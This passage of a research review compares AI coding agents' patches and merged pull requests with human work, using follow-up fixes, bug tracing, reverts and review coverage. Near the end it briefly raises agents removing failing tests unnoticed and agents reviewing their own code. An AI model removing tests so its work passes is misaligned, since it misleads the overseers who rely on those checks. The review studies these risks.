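| Team Atlanta | 63 from the DARPA contest | Semantic correctness | about 71% (best agents) |
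| Al-Maamari | 64 in Java | Compiling, attack test and test suite | 24.8% |

On broad collections of bugs, the best agents of late 2025 and 2026 fixed roughly 60% to 70% correctly under demanding checks. A team that gives an agent known vulnerabilities of ordinary difficulty can expect a success rate closer to that range than to 26%, provided the agent can compile and test its work. For bugs as complex as 1Password's six, a low success rate is still plausible.

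These rates are also going out of date. Between Team Atlanta's two measurements, an agent's share of semantically correct patches rose from about 62% to about 80%. Newer models have already replaced the two that 1Password tested and would probably do better on the same six bugs.

### What reviewers would have to catch

All these rates are for candidate patches, so they don't measure how many faults reach users. That also depends on what share of the faults is caught before release.

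Suppose a project receives 100 patches like 1Password's, 26 clean and 74 faulty. If its reviewers approve all the clean patches and stop 90% of the faulty ones, they will merge about 33 patches, of which seven (22%) are faulty. To match Li and Paxson's estimate of 11% for merged human security patches, the reviewers would have to stop 96% of the faulty ones. With the best agent in *PatchBench*, they would have to stop only 82%, if each unsolved task counts as a faulty patch. A better agent therefore makes the reviewers' job much easier, even if it never becomes as reliable as a good programmer.

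The patches are cheap to generate, but somebody still has to work out which ones are clean, and only about one in four is. An attempt with automated validation cost 1Password an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At the average success rate, that is around $8 to $11 for each clean patch.

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that this can take more effort than it saves. Judging whether a patch for a complex vulnerability is fully correct often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on code they end up rejecting. The argument is convincing for bugs like the one in Spring AI, where the hard part is seeing that the evaluator is the problem. It is much less convincing for a missing size check, where a reviewer can often confirm the fix in a few minutes.

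## What happens after AI pull requests are merged

The laboratory tests evaluated patches that no project had reviewed. To learn how many faults get past review, researchers follow merged pull requests and look for later repairs. Most of these studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, with a smaller sample of people's pull requests for comparison. It covers five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most of these studies analyse pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, so the models behind them are at least 16 months old. The pull requests include new features and documentation as well as bug fixes.

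### From candidate fix to verified fix

*Who Finishes the Job?*, by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, follows 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones, all from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

The first step was to find candidate fixes for each merged pull request. A later pull request qualified if it merged into the same project within 30 days, had the dataset's label for a fix, and changed at least one of the same files, excluding files that change in nearly every pull request, such as changelogs.

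Many candidate fixes are unrelated to the earlier change. For example, if an agent adds a discount field to the invoicing program and somebody corrects a date format in the same file a week later, the correction is a candidate fix even though the discount field works. It would be a verified fix only if it repaired something the agent's pull request had broken, got wrong or left incomplete. Verified fixes therefore include repairs to regressions, to incomplete fixes and to bugs in new features, and the study doesn't separate them.

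Two researchers labelled 50 pairs of pull requests by hand and agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled the other 4,716 pairs. To check the model, one researcher labelled 100 further pairs and agreed with 54 of the 60 that the model had called direct fixes. That is a precision of 90%, so about one in ten verified fixes is probably mislabelled. The precision was the same for agents' and people's merges, so the model was probably not biased towards either group.

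### Agents' merges needed more repairs

Of the 4,505 merged agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every candidate fix would have overstated the rate of verified fixes about fivefold.

The human pull request data ends a month earlier than the agent data, so the researchers cut both off at June 28, 2025 before comparing them.

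| Author of the merged change | Merged pull requests | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 2,012 | 20.9% | 3.68% |
| People | 4,063 | 14.7% | 2.34% |

They report the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. Among the agents' merges, 74 had a verified fix and 1,938 didn't, so the odds were 0.038. Among people's merges, 95 did and 3,968 didn't, so the odds were 0.024. The ratio of the two is about 1.6. Because verified fixes were rare in both groups, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages, so agents' merges had a verified fix about 1.6 times as often as people's.

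That simple ratio could mislead if agents worked mostly in projects that repair everything quickly. The researchers therefore compared agents with people within each of the 218 projects that had both, then combined the results. The odds that a merge was repaired were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small, or agents' odds could be more than double. The gap in the table is 1.3 percentage points, or about one extra repaired merge in every 75.

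The odds ratio of 1.62 may be too high because the researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their two groups, and AIDev includes only a sample of the pull requests that people wrote. They missed any fix made in a human pull request outside that sample. People made 89% of the verified fixes to human merges but only 27% of those to agent merges, so missing human fixes would lower the measured fix rate more for human merges.

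Both rates also understate the share of merges that were faulty. The search misses late repairs, unnoticed faults, repairs in other files, and repairs inside pull requests labelled as something other than a fix. In both groups, half of the first month's fixes came within a week.

### Who made the repairs

The same product that wrote the original change, such as Copilot, also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to merged agent changes, though a developer may well have noticed the fault and asked for the repair. Among agents with at least 40 fixes, the share ranged from 59% for Codex to 95% for Copilot. If agents write most of the repairs, people spend less time programming fixes for agents' faults, but every repair is another pull request to review.

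People seem to make a much larger share of the changes to agents' code when researchers count all later changes and not just fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev projects and found that people made 87.7% of later commits to agents' code. Even within 30 days, agents opened only about a quarter of the follow-up pull requests to Devin's code and 13% of those to the other agents' code. Rahman and colleagues think the two studies' results differ mainly because one counted only verified fixes. The missing human pull requests may also explain part of the difference, since Rahman and colleagues searched each project's full history.

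### Many commits were a warning sign

*Who Finishes the Job?* tested whether four measures available at merge time could help predict which pull requests would later need a fix: time under review, number of commits, amount of code rewritten after the first version, and number of review comments and similar items. Across all projects combined, the pull requests that later needed a fix were almost the same as the others on these measures. They had spent slightly less time in review and had slightly fewer review items.

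Pull requests with more commits had higher odds of a verified fix once the researchers compared merges within the same project and adjusted for the number of files changed. Ten times as many commits went with 6.1 times the odds, but tenfold differences are unusual because a typical merged agent pull request has between one and four commits. The same estimate implies that twice as many commits goes with roughly 1.7 times the odds. A long series of commits often means that the agent had trouble getting the change right, and some problems may remain after the merge.

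Within projects, pull requests with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a fix. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also contain more faults, so this doesn't show that reviewing code makes it worse. Time under review had no clear effect within projects.

### More bug fixing, but not more change overall

Counting follow-up fixes per pull request doesn't account for how many lines the pull request added. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, instead tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For each line that an agent or a person added, they checked whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and classified any such commit by its purpose.

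Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate for people's lines (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there is no clear difference in overall maintenance. But bug fixes, security fixes and reverts together changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

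People made more than half of the bug fixes to code written by agents. The odds that a human commit was corrective were about 9% higher when agents' share of the project's code had been ten percentage points higher the month before.

Rahman and colleagues made the same comparison on their own data and found that the result depended on how they classified the commits. One commit had a message beginning "fix:" but only tidied the style of 128 lines that Devin had written, so that an automated check would pass. A keyword rule counted this commit as a repair, but two of the three language models they tried did not. Agents' lines received corrective changes at 0.68 times the human rate with keyword-based labels and 1.37 times with language models' labels. Neither rate was statistically distinguishable from the human rate.

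This weakens Xia and Miller's finding but doesn't refute it. Their classifier also used keyword rules, with a language model for unclear cases, but it matched one researcher's labels on 100 commits far better than Rahman and colleagues' rules matched their own labels. Xia and Miller's result also agrees with the odds ratio of 1.62 for follow-up fixes. But both estimates have intervals that begin only slightly above 1, so a modest change of method could remove either effect.

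Xia and Miller also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on the files in each commit before and after the change. Per line of code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security findings as people and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Such programs raise false alarms, so these findings are only possible vulnerabilities.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found the opposite with a simpler search of older pull requests from AIDev. Kraishan looked for insecure patterns covering eight types of weakness and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller used a much broader tool and counted findings per line instead of affected pull requests. Both results could be correct for what each study measured, so it remains unclear whether agents' merged code is less secure in general.

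### Faults in merged bug fixes

Few of these studies look at bug fixes separately. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects, using SonarQube, a code quality checker, to compare each project before and after the merge. Of these fixes, 190 (16%) introduced at least one new issue.

Nearly nine in ten of the 1,190 new issues were "code smells", such as duplicated text or overcomplicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break anything. Only 48 were bugs, though SonarQube rated 41 of them at its highest severity. In almost half of these bugs, the code passed the wrong number of values to a function, which makes a Python program fail when it reaches that line. This can happen when a patch changes a function but doesn't update all the code that calls it.

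SonarQube found few bugs, but it can't detect a patch that runs normally and gives the wrong answer. Cynthia and colleagues also had no human fixes for comparison.

### Reverts point in different directions

A revert seems a clearer sign of failure than a follow-up fix, because somebody decided to undo the change. But whether agents look better or worse than people depends on the study and the agent. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's, and their attempt to trace bugs back to commits also favoured the agents.

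Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, while the other three agents were close to the human rate. These percentages are probably too high, because Kraishan counted any commit to the pull request's most-changed file whose message mentioned a revert, even if it reverted somebody else's change. Many of Codex's 17,756 pull requests came from projects that had no human pull requests in the comparison, and its rate may be lower because those projects revert less.

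*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests contain at least one reverting commit. These commits are part of the pull requests, so they can undo earlier steps before anything reaches the main code, and some of them show faults being caught in time. The figure is therefore not the share of pull requests that projects later reverted.

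The rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. Part of that gap probably comes from how the products work, since merged Codex pull requests typically have one commit, with no earlier commit to undo, while Copilot's typically have four.

Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits and attributed 22% to unintended side effects or overengineering, 22% to code that didn't work correctly, and 12% to problems with dependencies (outside software that a project relies on). When a fix causes a regression, the reason is usually an unintended side effect, and agents seem to cause these about as often as they write incorrect code.

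### How many pull requests had a review

Lack of review could explain some of the later repairs. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review. Another 22.7% were reviewed only by AI tools, and the remaining 15.9% had visible human participation.

These figures include unmerged pull requests, and a maintainer may read a change carefully without leaving a comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 364 merged pull requests inspected by hand. In total, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made changes.

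In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found human participation in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's, so the missing reviews don't show that maintainers treat agents more leniently. Only 29% of agents' pull requests in those projects had no recorded review, compared with 74% in all the other projects. The overall share without a recorded review, 61.4%, therefore depends heavily on projects that record few reviews of agents' work.

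About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests.

Review has also become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. But the reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task. That person was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work now gets more independent review than people's if that person counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

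Xia and Miller looked for a link between skipped reviews and a project's "agentic maintenance burden", which is how often later commits changed lines written by agents relative to lines written by people. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review was associated with a burden about 6% higher.

The evidence for this link is weak. The 95% interval for a ten-point rise runs from about 0.1% to 12%, and the six project characteristics in the model together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. The burden also includes changes made to add features or tidy code, so a higher burden doesn't necessarily mean more faults. Xia and Miller suggest that weak testing goes with a higher burden too, but they found a higher burden where tests made up more of the changed files, though this estimate isn't statistically significant.

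Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that skipping review caused the extra work. A young project with one or two developers may skip most reviews and also rewrite its code every few weeks. To separate the effect of review from that of the project, researchers would have to compare similar changes within the same project, ideally with review assigned at random, and none of these studies did that.

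## Tracing bugs back to commits written by AI

Follow-up studies start with a merged change and look for later repairs to it. Other studies start with a repair and trace it back to the change that made it necessary. These have mostly found that agents' commits introduce no more bugs than people's, even though agents' merged pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of a verified follow-up fix.

In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) introduced SZZ, named after their initials, which is now the standard way to trace a bug back to the commit that caused it. It needs only a project's change history and bug reports, so researchers can run it on thousands of commits without understanding the code.

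### How SZZ works

Suppose an agent fixed the "1,250" bug in the invoicing program on March 3 by deleting every comma. The French shop reported its wrong invoices on April 10. On May 20 a developer named Ben simplified the function's last line. On June 2 another developer, Ana, repaired the French invoices by changing the last two lines. Just before Ana's fix, the function looked like this:

| Line | Code | Last changed by | Date |
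| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `text = text.strip()` | Ana | January 12 |
| 2 | `text = text.replace(",", "")` | the agent | March 3 |
| 3 | `return float(text)` | Ben | May 20 |

SZZ begins by finding commits that fix bugs. Ana's commit qualifies because she wrote "Fixed bug 417" in its message and the bug tracker lists report 417 as fixed. SZZ then compares the file before and after her commit and finds that she changed lines 2 and 3. It looks up who last changed each line in the version history (in Git, with `git blame`), and finds the agent's commit for line 2 and Ben's for line 3. Ben made his change after the French shop had complained, so he can't have caused the bug, and SZZ drops his commit. That leaves the agent's commit as the one that introduced the bug.

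As an exception to the rule about dates, the original method keeps a late commit that was itself a fix, because that commit may have been a failed attempt to repair the same bug.

Śliwerski and colleagues applied SZZ to two large projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser project Mozilla. In Eclipse, 11.4% of changes to files later led to a fix, compared with 41.5% in Mozilla. Differences this large are another reason to compare agents with people working on the same project.

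### Where the tracing goes wrong

Suppose instead that the function crashes when somebody leaves the field empty. Ana could fix it by adding a line that returns zero for empty text, without changing any existing line, so SZZ would have no old line to look up. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), standard SZZ can't handle such fixes. This is a serious gap because programmers often forget a case, and the natural fix is to add the missing check.

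SZZ can also list edits that did not cause the bug. If Ben had simplified line 3 in March instead of May, SZZ would have listed his commit too, although it had nothing to do with commas. If he had changed only the style of the quotation marks on line 2, he would have been the last person to edit that line, and SZZ would have listed his commit and missed the agent's. Some later versions of SZZ skip edits that change only layout or comments.

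The faulty line may even be in a different file from the fix. *AgentSZZ* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of bug-introducing commits cannot be found by looking up lines.

Finding the fixes is also difficult. Śliwerski and colleagues looked for bug numbers in commit messages and checked each one against the bug's record, because a message such as "Updated copyrights to 2004" looks like a reference to bug 2004. They could connect only 47% of Eclipse's fixed bugs to a change. Many newer studies ignore the bug tracker and search messages for words such as "fix" or "crash". Rahman and colleagues found that such a search can count harmless edits as fixes. It also misses fixes with messages such as "handle French invoices", and it provides no report date, which researchers need to rule out changes made after the bug was reported.

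Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used the version of SZZ in PyDriller, a tool for analysing Git histories. They cite a test in which it found 67% of known bug-introducing commits, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced the bug. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures and is 1 for a perfect tool, was 0.49. Newer tools that use language models do better. One, in *Beyond Blame* (2026), scored between 0.48 and 0.74 on three datasets. The comparisons of AI and human code described below all use older, simpler methods.

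Errors that affect agents and people equally make the difference between them look smaller. Suppose 9% of agents' pull requests and 6% of people's introduce a bug. A tool that finds two thirds of these and wrongly flags another 8% of each group's pull requests would report rates of 14% and 12%. The agents' true rate is 50% higher than people's, but the measured rate is only 17% higher.

### Agents' commits compared with people's

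Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bugs to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones, all from Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal stages and drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each.

In all four stages, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a bug-introducing commit. Only the difference in the last stage was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and one such result in four comparisons is weak evidence. Each stage had an average of about 570 pull requests from each group, so a gap of two percentage points, as in the example above, could easily be chance. The study makes a large difference between agents and people unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate one in either direction.

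The share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs also fell between the second and third stages (p = 0.001), though the effect was small. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned what to look for, or that the agents had improved. But people had less time to find bugs in the later code. And because the stages cover different dates in each project, the fall doesn't coincide with the release of any one model.

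*We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, an analysis by swatiahuja1 posted to the forum Hacker News, found a clearer advantage for agents. It used SZZ on 28 public projects and compared commits within each project, adjusting for the number of lines and files changed. Commits by agents that a developer was steering, such as Claude Code and Codex, had 0.57 times the odds of introducing a bug that human commits had (95% interval 0.42 to 0.76). For bots that work nearly alone, such as Devin, the figure was 0.75 (interval 0.43 to 0.95).

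The adjustment for size is reasonable, because large commits introduce more bugs. In Eclipse, commits that later led to a fix touched an average of 7.5 files, compared with 2.6 for the rest. But the adjustment can also hide extra bugs. If an agent writes twice as much code as a person would for the same job, users get the bugs in all of it, yet the adjusted figure compares the agent with people who also wrote twice as much. Agents may well write more code for the same job. In a small sample that Khosravani and Mockus took for their census, commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for people's commits in the same projects.

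### Leaving out fixes favours agents

Some versions of SZZ never count a fix as the source of a bug. swatiahuja1 points out that this makes agents look better than they are, because they do a disproportionate share of the fixing. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in the messages of 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of people's commits in the same projects. OpenHands and Aider, another agent, also had higher shares than people.

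The exempted commits may be the riskiest. In Eclipse, 23.7% of fixes led to another fix, compared with 8.1% of other changes. The gap in Mozilla was smaller, at 45.2% compared with 38.1%.

Suppose an agent and a person each make 100 commits and are equally reliable at each kind of work. The table below uses Eclipse's rates and roughly Claude Code's share of fixes.

| | Agent | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
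| Fixes among 100 commits | 55 | 42 |
| Commits that introduce a bug | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Commits counted if fixes are exempt | 3.6 | 4.7 |

The agent introduces 14% more bugs than the person because it does more of the risky work. With a method that excludes fixes, the agent appears to introduce 22% fewer, a ratio of 0.78. This bias alone could therefore produce a ratio close to the 0.75 for bots, though not the 0.57 for agents with a developer in charge. Excluding fixes also removes the commits needed to measure how often fixes cause regressions.

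To guard against this, swatiahuja1 repeated every result with a stricter version called B-SZZ, and advises readers not to believe a finding that does not hold up with B-SZZ. Because the choice of version can change the ratio so much, the analysis supports the conclusion that agents' commits were no worse than people's more strongly than the conclusion that they were much safer.

### Counting only the fixes that people made

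Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler substitute for SZZ in their census of 180 million repositories. For each bug fix that a person made, they checked whether an agent had written the previous commit to the same file. They then divided agents' share of those previous commits by agents' share of all commits in the project. Chance would produce a ratio of 1.

The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. If Claude Code had written 30% of a project's commits, its commits would come just before 30% of people's bug fixes by chance. A ratio of 0.33 means that they came just before only about 10% of those fixes.

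These ratios leave out fixes made by agents. Xia and Miller count agents as making nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' code. If people make nearly all the fixes to people's code, counting all fixes would raise Claude Code's ratio from 0.33 to about 0.6. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, people made 27% of the repairs to agents' merges and 89% of the repairs to their own. With that split, the ratio would rise to roughly 1, and Claude Code's apparent advantage would disappear.

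Chance is also the wrong baseline, because developers tend to make several commits to the same file in a row, so the commit before a person's change is often their own. An agent's commit would therefore come before a person's bug fix less often than chance predicts, even if agents wrote equally buggy code. To correct for this, researchers would have to check how often agents' commits come before people's other changes, such as new features.

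Khosravani and Mockus compared their shortcut with line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed on whether the source was an agent or a person 99% of the time. But line-by-line SZZ traced only 1.1% of the cases to an agent, so a rule that labeled every case "person" would also have agreed about 99% of the time.

Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality for a different reason. Their data are missing between 15% and 46% of later commits, so they often identified the wrong previous commit. The census therefore adds little to the case that agents introduce fewer bugs.

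### Changes that break other code

These comparisons cover other work besides bug fixes. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people separately for each type of task. They looked for breaking changes, which alter something that other code relies on. For example, if Ana renamed the function that reads amounts but didn't update one of its callers, that part of the invoicing program would crash.

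Their tool reconstructed pieces of Python files before and after each change and searched for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or an altered list of inputs. Two of the researchers each read 94 of the flagged changes, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. Overall, the tool flagged 3.45% of agents' file changes and 7.40% of people's, but the result depended on the task.

| Task | Agents' file changes flagged | People's file changes flagged |
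| --- | --- | --- |
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The title's "risky maintainers" refers to refactoring and chores. Ferdous and colleagues grouped bug fixes with new features as work that generates code, and the agents' rate for bug fixes was about half the human rate.

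That comparison may make agents look better than they are. People's pull requests averaged about 36 changes to Python files, and agents' about five, so a few very large pull requests could dominate the human rates. At the level of whole pull requests, the tool flagged 11.3% of agents' and 21.2% of people's. This measure is also inconclusive, because a large pull request has more chances to contain a breaking change.

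Many flagged changes are also harmless. The tool can't determine whether other code uses the altered function or whether the developers broke compatibility on purpose. It also can't detect a regression that leaves a function's name and inputs unchanged, such as the patch that deletes every comma.

The refactoring result still matters for bug fixes, because agents often refactor code while fixing bugs. Ferdous and colleagues cite a study which found that more than 53% of agents' refactoring happened in commits meant for something else.

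### Why the follow-up studies found more faults

Studies of AI code often use similar names for different measures. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 human ones and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI group (Knowles, 2025, *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work*). Those issues include poor readability, and CodeRabbit could count an issue without tracing a later bug to it.

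*Who Finishes the Job?* counts follow-up fixes that add something the agent left out, which SZZ usually misses. If agents leave out cases more often than people do, they will look worse in a follow-up study than in a tracing study of the same code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study of 333 bugs in AI-generated Python code in which misunderstood instructions and missing corner cases were the most common types. That result fits this explanation, but the study had no human code for comparison. Researchers could test the explanation by running SZZ on the verified follow-up fixes and counting how many it misses, but none of these studies did.

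In *Will It Survive?* (2026), corrections made up 26.3% of the later changes to agents' code and 23.0% of the later changes to people's code. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents' code needed more corrections, because the number would be the same if developers changed it about an eighth less often overall. swatiahuja1 did find that agents' lines lasted longer.

The age of code can greatly affect simple counts. *The Post-Merge Fate of Agentic Code* (2026), a summary of Xia and Miller's study, reports that 75.8% of agents' lines survived, compared with 65.6% of people's, yet later commits changed agents' lines at 1.11 times the human rate. More of the agents' lines probably survived because many were newer and had had less time to change. Counting only surviving lines would have made agents' code look more stable.

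Differences in observation time don't explain the odds of 1.62, however, because *Who Finishes the Job?* tracked every pull request for the same 30 days. Xia and Miller followed lines of code for 180 days and still found the gap in bug fixes, which is evidence against the possibility that people just notice agents' faults sooner than human ones.

Who makes the repairs matters a great deal for the census, which counted only fixes made by people. It can't explain the other two tracing results, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues and swatiahuja1 both counted fixes by anyone.

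Agents and people also do different work. Khosravani and Mockus report that in AIDev, the dataset behind most follow-up studies, 43.0% of agents' pull requests added features, compared with 29.4% of people's. New features probably need more repairs than documentation or small fixes. Even if every repair went to a new feature, this difference would give agents only about 1.46 times as many repairs per pull request (43.0 divided by 29.4). If features needed repair twice as often as other work, the figure would be about 1.1. The mix of tasks could therefore account for part of the 1.62, but for all of it only if the true value is near the bottom of its interval.

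Fixes outnumber features in commits, the reverse of the mix in pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus could check this with Devin, which leaves traces in both. Features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, and fixes made up 27% of its pull requests but 46% of its commits. A study of commits and a study of pull requests can therefore find different fault rates for the same agent.

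Within each type of work, agents may also get the easier jobs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people used agents most for documentation, dependency management and testing. An edit to documentation can hardly introduce a bug, so a fault rate that includes such edits makes agents look safer at writing code than they are. Adjusting for size doesn't solve this, because it counts five lines of documentation the same as five lines of memory management. Easier jobs could explain why agents do well in the tracing studies, but they make the higher rate of follow-up fixes harder to explain.

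Better models could explain a little of the difference between *Who Finishes the Job?*, which compared agents with people on pull requests from before July 2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' study, which included some from as late as November 2025. But the dates don't fit that explanation well, because Xia and Miller's data ran until May 2026 and still showed corrective changes at 1.49 times the human rate. Until somebody repeats the comparison on code from newer models, a cautious team should plan for agents' merged changes to need up to about one and a half times as many repairs as people's.

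## A company that set out to double its output: what happened to review

The number of faults that reach users also depends on how many changes a project merges and how carefully reviewers check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked both at one software company for 28 months.

The unnamed company has several hundred engineers and sells a customer support platform to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no usage limits.

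The company gave He and colleagues the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. By then, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its label for AI-created work.

### Comparing developers with their earlier selves

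He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer first used one of the AI tools, as recorded in the tools' logs. Comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because the developers who took it up first were already opening far more pull requests than their coworkers.

Output can also change for reasons that affect everyone, such as holidays or the new target. To remove these effects, the researchers compared each person's change in output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose Ana went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she started using an agent, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The method attributes only her extra growth, about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18), to AI. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

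The method assumes that without AI, Ana's output would have changed as her colleagues' did. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but the adopters weren't chosen at random. If Ana started using an agent the same month she began a busy project, the agent's estimated effect would include the project's effect.

By this method, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the increase is uncertain, since estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

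### Three times the changes, one and a half times the reviewers

Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
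| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it handled about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those two dates, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

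The typical reviewer submitted about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed the change, since a careful reader may find nothing to say. But if people had read every change as carefully as before and found problems equally often, they should have commented more as the load grew. Either they were reading less carefully or the AI reviewers had already made some of their comments for them.

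Reviewers did not approve AI's work more readily than other work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-labeled ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labeled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. Review became thinner because the same people had a growing number of changes to review.

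Wider changes in software development are another possible explanation. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Awan concludes that the wider changes are the better explanation. The company study by He and colleagues has no second company for comparison, so some of the decline it measured might have happened anyway.

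Awan's comparison depends on knowing which repositories did not use agents. Khosravani and Mockus showed that searches miss many agents' commits, so some repositories in the comparison group may have used agents too.

### How the queue got shorter

The company's waiting times are better evidence that load mattered. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merging, which the slowest tenth of merged pull requests exceeded, climbed through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. From that figure alone, reviewers would have seemed to be catching up.

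Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the 90th percentile rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because a smaller share of merged pull requests received such a comment, down from a high of 48% before the mandate to 21% by the end. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

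He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Some open-source projects seem to make such choices already. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 25% of agents' bug fixes skipped review, as did 41% of their refactoring changes and 69% of their test changes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type.

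It makes sense to review bug fixes more often than tests, but 69% is a large share of tests to leave unread. A reviewer who skips them won't notice when an agent has removed a failing test. Refactoring shouldn't be skipped either, since it is one of the tasks where Ferdous and colleagues found that agents made more breaking changes than people.

Few companies seem to have set such rules. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey, sponsored by the review vendor CodeRabbit, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Only 14% said their organization had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%, and 47% said their organization relied on agents to review the code those agents had written.

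### Reverts and follow-up fixes did not rise

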